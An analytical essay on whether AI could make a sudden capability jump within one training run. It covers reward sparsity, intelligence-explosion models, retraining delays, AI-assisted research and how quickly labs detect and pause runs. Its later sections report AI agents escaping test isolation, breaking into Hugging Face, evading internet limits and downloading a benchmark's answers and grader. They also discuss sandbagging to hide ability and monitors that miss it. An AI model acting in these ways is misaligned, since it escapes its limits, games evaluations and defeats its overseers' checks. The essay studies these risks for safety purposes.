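If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would have a success in only about one group of 16 out of every 625. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried several more elaborate learning methods on a task that their model never solved, and none of them worked. When they added easier versions of the task to the training data, the ordinary method eventually solved the hard one.

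Once successes start to appear, each one makes further successes more likely. Suppose the odds of success start at 1 in 10,000 and double every 50 steps. The model succeeds 2.5% of the time after 400 steps, 29% after 600, and 87% after 800. Someone looking at the success rate would see a long plateau and then a leap, although the odds had been doubling steadily from the start. They could have predicted the leap by sampling enough attempts early in the run, since about 6 in 4,000 would succeed at step 200, up from fewer than one at the start.

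Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their invented language. Training with an all-or-nothing reward alone failed, so they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. That stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and for another 450 steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then it found the key strategy, and its success rate quickly rose to nearly 100%. The run made 768 attempts per step, so even a success rate of 0.5% would have meant about four successes at each step. If the rate was rising before the jump, engineers who counted these successes might have noticed progress well in advance.

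### Curves that level off

Over a wide range of problems, progress is smoother. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's pass rate *R*, the share of attempts that succeed, depends on the computing power *C* spent on reinforcement learning. They fitted this S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* the ceiling, *M* the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* the steepness of the curve. If *B* is 1, doubling the computing power from *M* to 2*M* takes the model from 50% to 67% of its total gain, but doubling it from 10*M* to 20*M* only takes it from 91% to 95%.

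In the longest run, which trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling depended on the training method. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If a developer made a change like this during a run, performance could rise above what the earlier curve predicted.

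Fitting the curve also requires some data from the period when performance is improving. Khatri and colleagues generally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress was less regular, and nobody could have fitted a useful curve to Sun and colleagues' results while the model was still failing almost every time. Cheng and colleagues found that how well such curves predict the rest of a run depends on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

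### Byrnes's argument for a new algorithm

All these forecasts assume that developers will keep using roughly the same methods. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks they won't. According to Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, and he expects the real threat to come from AI that learns more like a brain.

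In 2025, Byrnes set out the case for a sudden takeoff. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he reasons from the human brain. He regards the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system, simple enough for a small part of our genome to specify. He concludes that there is a relatively simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack and that researchers will eventually find, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would stay obscure until shortly before it became superhuman. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and would attract little attention until it could do things that language models couldn't. By then most of the work would be done, because a system that can reach human understanding by itself can probably go further with more training. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first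 impressive results to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could make that whole transition, perhaps within a week.

He also expects such a run to need very little hardware. He estimates that it would take about a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022, so tens of thousands of groups would be able to do it. None of this depends on AI improving itself, though he thinks self-improvement could speed up the process further.

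Critics questioned almost every step. Some doubted that the brain is simple, since its development may contain much structure that a gene count doesn't capture. Others doubted Byrnes's estimate that a single gaming chip might be enough hardware. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections needs one byte, a model of it would take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a chip. Critics also raised a Christiano-style objection that weaker versions of a new algorithm would come first. Byrnes answered that a gradual takeoff requires something to slow progress between the first useful system and a superhuman one, and that he can't see what it would be.

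The time needed to gather experience may limit how far one run can go. AlphaZero could play millions of games in hours because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, but a system learning to run a company or a laboratory would often have to wait for real-world results. Byrnes expects many copies learning in parallel to solve this. His view that imitation limits language models to roughly what humans know looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI has since proved mathematical results that no person had. His account of how one run could produce a takeoff is coherent, but it depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, and he puts a takeoff in a single run at the fast end of his range.

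### What made board games special

AlphaZero had a perfect simulation of its world, an exact score and unlimited practice. Mathematics now comes close to meeting all three conditions, because software can check every step of a formal proof and generate new problems endlessly. The main difference is that mathematics has no opponent that improves along with the model, so a person or another AI has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty. A proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting.

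Coding meets the conditions less fully. Programs run on the same machines that train the model, so practice is plentiful, but the score usually comes from tests, which can miss mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small language model that had to replace six digits with six pairs of digits. The checker looked only at the last pair, so an answer with only that pair right earned the same reward as a fully correct one. A model can keep getting better at passing such a checker without getting better at the task.

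Outside mathematics and code, there may be no reliable answer to compare a model's output against, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out. Developers can train a second model to score the output, but DeepSeek decided against this for R1-Zero because it found that the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses.

AI research meets the conditions only in part. Its experiments run on computers and often produce exact numbers, such as a loss or a training time, but scoring whether an idea is important or will work in a larger model is much harder. Practice also takes a lot of computing power, and some of Khatri and colleagues' experiments took 16,000 GPU-hours each. Even in the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, a developer could complete at most about 290,000 experiments of that size in nine months, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. Smaller experiments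 would need far less computing power, but Khatri and colleagues found that a method that looks better in small experiments can turn out worse in large ones.

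## Whether a run could improve itself, and how retraining sets the pace

AlphaZero became very good at chess, but not at designing chess programs. DeepMind's engineers had fixed its learning method in advance, and nothing it learned could change that method. To make a sudden jump by improving itself, a model would need to be skilled at AI research, so that each gain in ability helps produce the next.

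The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

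Many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", as Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Each machine can design a better one without ability ever rising very far. If ability starts at 100 and successive redesigns add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, every machine beats the last but none reaches 120. Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends on the returns from reinvesting ability in further improvement. Low returns would make progress fizzle out, moderate returns would give steady growth like that of the world economy, and high returns would give an explosion. Good's argument doesn't show which to expect. It also leaves out how long each redesign takes, which is crucial for a claim about a single training run.

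### The loop of research and training

With today's methods, the self-improvement loop would start with copies of a model proposing changes to the training method, writing the code and running experiments. If some changes work, the developer can train an equally capable model with less computing power, or a more capable one with the same amount. The developer then trains a new model with the improved method, which takes over the research.

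AI could also help to design and make chips, but the benefits would take longer to arrive. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, puts the delays at days to months for software, many months for new chip technology and years for new factories. On these estimates, only the software loop is fast enough to matter within a run.

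Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled that loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can already do all the work of AI researchers and that the number of chips stays fixed. In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Each further doubling needs more papers, because researchers find the easiest improvements first, but there are also more AIs to write them:

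| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months | Papers needed (explosion) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before. In the explosive case, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to eventually slow progress, but don't know how far above human ability those limits are.

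The general version of the model uses *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as much AI labour is available, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the results are:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until software becomes infinite |
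|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | Never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 5.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Lermen uses this as a simple model of automated research in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), and acknowledges that it leaves out slow experiments, limited hardware and diminishing returns. Exponential growth would not be new. By Lermen's figures, the world's computing capacity for AI doubles every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight. Together they double effective computing power about every 3.7 months.

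Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Across many kinds of algorithm, for example, efficiency rose by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, which suggests an *r* of about 4. Epoch AI's more careful estimates were mostly lower, with central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 1.4 for image recognition, where the range was 0.8 to 2.4.

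Eth and Davidson raise these figures to allow for post-training and new abilities, then lower them because past researchers had more chips every year. Their final range is roughly 0.5 to 2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, while at the top the explosion is over in about three and a half months. They give an explosion a 30 to 60% chance if the number of chips stayed fixed and nobody stepped in to prevent it. So the historical evidence doesn't establish whether automated research would speed up or slow down, or how quickly.

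### Experiments and the need to retrain

Testing ideas for better training requires chips. If AI supplied a thousand times as many ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, most ideas would have to wait to be tested. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called this the strongest objection to very fast software progress, though not a decisive one. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs before starting, and stop each test as soon as the result was clear. More efficient software would also reduce the compute needed for every experiment.

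How much this would help is uncertain. Eth and Davidson point out that if the best models became much larger, experiments on small ones might reveal little about them. Past researchers could also find easy improvements whenever bigger computers became available, which wouldn't happen with a fixed number of chips.

Training the new model takes time as well. Suppose a generation takes 15 months of research and then 3 months of training. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the generation would still take 4.5 months, so progress would be only four times as fast. Even instant research couldn't make it more than six times as fast. Real developers do research while a model trains, but the new model still can't help until it's trained.

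Developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable. Faster progress in algorithms would also give them a reason to shorten runs, because a longer run would finish with outdated methods. By Epoch AI's formula, the best length for a run would fall from 8.6 months to about 32 days if algorithms improved ten times as fast as they do today.

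In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow an explosion. The calculation starts just after a company has trained an AI that can do all AI research, with software progress about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version without retraining, AI benefits from each discovery immediately. In the version with retraining, half the chips look for better methods and the other half keep training the same model, adding to what it has already learned. The table gives the months until software becomes infinite, with Davidson's assumptions converted into values of *r*:

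| *r* | No retraining | Retraining, after a 100-day first run | Retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson concluded that an explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months if runs still took about three months when it began. Frontier runs now take more than seven months on Epoch's trend, which would lengthen the delay. Davidson also found that retraining matters more if AI automates research suddenly. If the transition were gradual, companies would have shortened their runs before AI took over the research. If a sudden jump in ability brought full automation by surprise, runs would still be months long when the explosion began, which would tend to slow it.

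### Why the length of a generation matters

The explosive curves in these models depend on treating improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the loop moves in steps, because each improvement takes time to make and put to use. Ord calls the length of one cycle the "generation time".

If the generation time is fixed, ability can't become infinite by any particular date, because only a limited number of generations fit into the time available and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If generations get shorter, infinitely many of them may fit into a finite time, and ability can then become infinite by a definite date. Ord proves that this happens exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and ability grows without limit over successive generations. Adding the same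 amount of ability each generation is enough to meet the second condition.

Fermi's uranium pile shows how much generation time can matter. According to Yudkowsky, when the pile became self-sustaining, each generation of neutrons was only 0.06% larger than the one before, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, the same growth per generation would have doubled their number every tenth of a second.

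For AI, suppose that the first generation takes three months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before. If *q* is below 1, all the generations together take 3/(1 − *q*) months:

| *q* | Second generation (months) | Third generation (months) | First ten generations (months) | All generations (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.92 | 13.4 | 15 |
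| 0.9 | 2.70 | 2.43 | 19.5 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 2.71 | 24.1 | 60 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 30.0 | No limit |

A small error in *q* can make a forecast wrong by years. If a forecaster estimates *q* at 0.9 but the true value is 0.95, the explosion takes 60 months instead of the predicted 30. If the true value is 1.0, it never happens. Three generations would probably be too few to tell 0.9 from 0.95, because the length of the second would differ by only four or five days and the third by about eight. A faulty data centre or a cautious safety team could easily cause a longer delay. The ratio could also change later, for instance if developers ran out of ways to shorten training.

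Ord similarly argues that tiny differences near the border between kinds of growth have enormous effects, but researchers can measure AI ability only roughly. If the growth rate of ability rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, and keeps rising by ten points a month, ability grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. So even a rising growth rate doesn't show that ability will become infinite by a definite date. The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon could become infinite simply because an AI stopped failing at the kinds of task in METR's test.

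Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to nearly zero. If none could be shorter than a month and *q* were 0.8, the first five generations would take about ten months, and a new one would follow every month after that. If each generation doubled ability, ability would then grow about 4,000-fold a year. A minimum generation time would therefore rule out infinite growth but not a takeoff. Ord also warns that making research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even if nothing accelerated further.

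### Changing a run while it is under way

Every generation in that example is a separate training run, so even the six-month series would be a takeoff across many runs. For a takeoff to happen within one run, a checkpoint would have to improve the rest of that run through its software, its data or the way the model learns.

Faster software helps only with the part of the run that remains. If a checkpoint makes training *s* times as efficient after *m* months of a nine-month run, the whole run does the work of *m* + *s*(9 − *m*) ordinary months:

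| Month of the improvement | Training becomes twice as efficient | Training becomes ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months' work | 63 months' work |
| 6 | 12 months' work | 36 months' work |
| 8 | 10 months' work | 18 months' work |

By comparison, a run with five times the computing power, which is a year's growth, would do 45 months' work in the same nine months. Only a tenfold improvement at month 3 exceeds that. But early checkpoints are the least capable, and the finished previous model would usually be the better researcher until the new one overtakes it. A checkpoint from pretraining would also need some post-training before it could do research. So an improvement early in a run would probably come from people or an older model.

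Changes to data or learning rules could save time, and some could also raise the level at which progress stops, as higher numerical precision did when Khatri and colleagues tried it. Other changes would require a different network design. If the existing weights didn't fit that design, the developer would have to start a new run.

Davidson's retraining calculation roughly shows how a run that kept improving itself might go. It starts with a model that took 100 days and 10^29 FLOP to train. In the 16-month case, effective training (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) reaches 1.6 times the original amount after 60 more days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (These multiples come from Forethought's day-by-day figures; the accompanying text gives larger ones.) At the current rates Epoch reports for computing power and algorithms combined, a 13-fold gain takes a little over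 11 months, so progress over those 200 days would be less than twice as fast as today's.

The increase is slow at first because the original 100 days of training outweigh anything the improved methods can add. Most of the explosion comes in the later months. The explosion also begins with a model that can already do all AI research, whereas a model improving itself during a run would have to reach that level with months of training left. On these assumptions, a complete explosion would be hard to fit into one run.

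Updating a finished model allows faster rounds of improvement than retraining from scratch. Davidson said in 2023 that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) often used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. On the chips from a nine-month run, that would take under three days, so about a hundred rounds could fit into another nine months. Improving prompts and tools can take even less time. Davidson found that a single improvement of these kinds often helped in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute, and sometimes more than twenty times.

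Davidson thinks such updates could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. Ord is more sceptical. An AI could redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, within seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model doesn't change, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved enormously in mathematics with little extra training, suggests that updates to the weights can go further. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, however, gains levelled off unless the researchers changed the method. A hundred rounds of updates would need a steady supply of new methods, and nobody has shown that AI can provide one.

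If models kept learning while in use, training would have no clear end. A takeoff could then count as happening within one run simply because the run never stopped.

### What AI already does in training runs

AI already does a lot of the work of building new models. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself*, which has figures up to May 2026, that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its main codebase. In one case, a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a brief description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

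Repairs like this prevent delays, but they don't change the training method. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how inefficient the original code was and isn't a measure of real training speed. A 52-fold speedup in the middle of a frontier training run would be a very large jump, but developers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from their own code.

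Claude has also done research with little human direction. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, which is a serious limitation for any loop that depends on small experiments.

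Models are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic had models suggest a next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But when the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

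OpenAI describes similar changes, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher safely. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents do a growing share of the monitoring and troubleshooting of research runs. People still assign the work and had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

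*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the figure as 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight human hours. Effort is a poor measure of progress, since an agent can spend a day on a bad idea. But the trend is steep, since the agents' total was still below the human total in June.

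These examples show AI helping people keep runs going and prepare later ones. Anthropic doesn't report any case of a checkpoint redesigning its own run, and it says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. If AI ever could, Anthropic expects computing power to set the pace. For now, people can still interrupt training. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning after a recent security incident while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Help Net Security.

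### The chips left over when training ends

A model's contribution to research could grow much faster after training ends, because the chips that trained it are then free to run it. Davidson calculated the effect for GPT-4 in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training at 3×10^25 FLOP. If that took four months, the chips performed about 3×10^18 operations a second. Generating one token would take about 10^12 operations, so the same chips could generate about 3 million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each. The chips couldn't hold 300,000 copies of the weights, but they wouldn't need to, because one copy can work on many tasks at the same time.

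The number is so large because learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. If a run processes *D* tokens in *T* seconds, its chips can later generate roughly 3*D*/*T* tokens a second, whatever the model's size. On Davidson's assumptions, GPT-4 learned from about 10 trillion tokens in about 10 million seconds, which again gives 3 million tokens a second.

Davidson then imagined two successors, each with ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data as the model before. The chips that trained the second could run it on tens of millions of tasks. If it were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, and each token were worth a tenth of a second of expert thought, OpenAI's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions. The first such models might need to think much longer than a person to do equally good work.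 Even if they needed a thousand times as many tokens, they would be equivalent to tens of thousands of researchers.

Progress wouldn't speed up by nearly as much as the workforce grew, because the new researchers would share the same chips for experiments and often duplicate each other's work. Forethought cites estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress that range from 2-fold to 20-fold, and calls them very speculative. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treats the diminishing returns from parallel work and the distance to the limits of software as separate inputs, so its forecasts depend on guesses about both.

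Still, this arithmetic makes a jump after the run easier to explain than self-improvement during it. While training continues, chips that run a checkpoint for research aren't training the model. When the run ends, the developer has a finished model and can use the whole cluster to run copies of it. Those copies could start improving post-training and tools within days, without waiting for another long run.

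The change might not be abrupt. Davidson expected less capable models to speed up research before any model could match a human researcher, and OpenAI's agents may already be speeding it up. If the previous model could do most of the same research, replacing it with a new one would add much less than going from hundreds of people to millions of AI researchers in one step.

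## Whether a jump would be noticed while the run was under way

A developer that doesn't know how capable its half-trained model has become may keep training it, give it more tools or put copies of it to work on research. Before the developer can respond to a change in the weights, the software must save a checkpoint, engineers must choose and run tests, someone must read the results, and someone with enough authority must decide what to do.

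### How long each step takes

The times below are rough estimates, except the fast times for reading results and stopping the run, which come from an OpenAI training run in September 2026.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Save a checkpoint | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Wait for the next scheduled test | None | 4 weeks |
| Post-train the checkpoint so that it can attempt real tasks | None | 2 weeks |
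| Run the tests | 4 hours | 1 week |
| Read the results | 3 minutes | 3 days |
| Decide and stop the run | 2.5 hours | 1 week |

The fast column adds up to about seven and a half hours, and the slow column adds up to 60 days, more than a fifth of a nine-month run. Most of the 60 days is spent waiting for a test and preparing the model for it. A test of whether the model could complete a week-long project needs that preparation, though simple tests don't.

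Small tests are also noisy. If a model gets half of 200 questions right, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 5 points. A rise of less than about 10 points could therefore be chance. With 2,000 questions, that threshold falls to just over 3 points.

The harm from noticing a jump late depends on the kind of jump. An unnoticed jump during pretraining does little harm until someone gives the model tools. In reinforcement learning, the model may already be running code, and it can use a new ability before anyone has tested for it. If the model were improving its own training, a 60-day delay would matter much more late than early, because most of the growth in Davidson's retraining calculation comes in the later months.

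### What the companies require during training

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and during development as well for one with Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

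OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. But it looks for harmful behaviour, such as data theft, so it would not flag a model that suddenly became an excellent AI researcher and behaved well.

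Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied capability tests to growth in effective computing power. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months of post-training improvements. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents, so these thresholds may no longer apply.

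Suppose a nine-month run uses five times as much computing power as its predecessor and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so it ends with 15 times as much effective computing power. It would pass the fourfold mark after 2.4 months and the sixfold mark after 3.6 months, but would end before reaching the next mark under either rule. If the model made a jump after four months, these computing rules alone would not require a test during the remaining five.

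In 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that might automate AI research. These reviews could catch a jump before the company put copies of a finished model to use, but not while the model was still in training.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the warning signs were slow to reach the right people. In late May, one internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. The alert that uncovered the incident came on 19 July, more than seven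 weeks after the team first noticed the behavior.

OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more common as the run went on. Nobody had looked for this trend at the time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and so over a week before the actual alert. This estimate may be optimistic, since the company has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

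OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day the alert came. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It gave both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons.

Detection was faster on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this caused confusion about whether the run was supposed to stop, and that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging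 the alert.

OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the wider halt to 25 September, five days after the incident. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI put the pause at 11 days, presumably counting from the day it stopped the first run.

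A company can interrupt even its most important training run and resume it later, though OpenAI says its summer measures caused great cost and delay. A model would learn very little more in two and a half hours, which is only 0.04% of a nine-month run, but an agent already on the internet could do a lot in that time.

Anthropic also stopped work in some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had earlier argued that advancing capabilities did not create an immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Nearly all of these stops were responses to bad behaviour. Astra's rating is the only case in which a measured ability played a part, and OpenAI did not describe it as a jump above the trend.

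### How tests can miss a new ability

A test can't show much improvement if models already do very well on it. If a model answers 97% of the questions correctly, even an enormous jump in ability can add only three points to its score. Harder tests leave more room, but the highest achievable score may be unclear. Before the July incident involving the cybersecurity test ExploitGym, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution.

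Test results also depend on the instructions and tools a model is given. Davidson found that better prompts and tools can help as much as using five times the training compute, so a poorly equipped test could understate a model's ability by about a year of growth in computing power. The set-up also affects behaviour. In a test that OpenAI designed after the July incident, the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. After pausing internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length and variety of the model's real work.

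Some abilities go unmeasured because nobody thinks to test for them. The agents in the July incident were supposed to work separately, but they divided the labour and built on each other's discoveries. Testing one agent at a time could not have measured what the group could do.

Models can also recognise tests. The agent in the September run guessed that its task came from a public benchmark, then downloaded the questions and the scoring program. Agents working on ExploitGym read about how its scoring worked and spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version didn't include. In both cases the agents were trying to raise their scores. A model trying to avoid attention could use the same knowledge to do badly on purpose, which would hide a jump. Measurements inside the network might expose this, but so far researchers have mostly recognised the early signs in such measurements after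 the change had happened.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Judging AI's contribution to research well is especially important for noticing self-improvement, but the evidence can be thin. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, a METR review concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

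Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought it showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it. A company that watches only for full automation could miss the start of an acceleration.

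METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Nobody could have used the absence of such reports as evidence while the model was in training.

### The proposals of Chan and colleagues

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) called on governments to prepare before an acceleration starts, warning in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The 22 authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*.

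They concede four obstacles to an explosion. Improvements become harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some research tasks may resist automation, and training runs take time. They think AI could overcome these obstacles but describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. For example, they cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for *r*, the returns to research effort, in three areas of AI research. In two of those areas, the range of uncertainty extends below 1, the level needed for an explosion. They found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

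Their illustrative calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and ignores limits on computing power and data. Software quality first doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, it would be only about twice as fast after nine months, so most of the acceleration would come in the second half of that period.

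Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to give governments a better view of how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, and compare this to the supervision of nuclear power stations and banks. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had earlier recommended that developers detect AI agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

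### Whether such measures would come in time

The argument that audits and pauses would suffice is strongest for self-improvement that builds over months. An auditor with access to checkpoints and research records could follow the trend without waiting for a company to publish anything. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be faster than before, but not yet overwhelming, for most of a year. The 2026 pauses show that companies can stop training once they decide to. Stopping would also halt a jump that comes from learning, since a model's weights don't change while training is paused.

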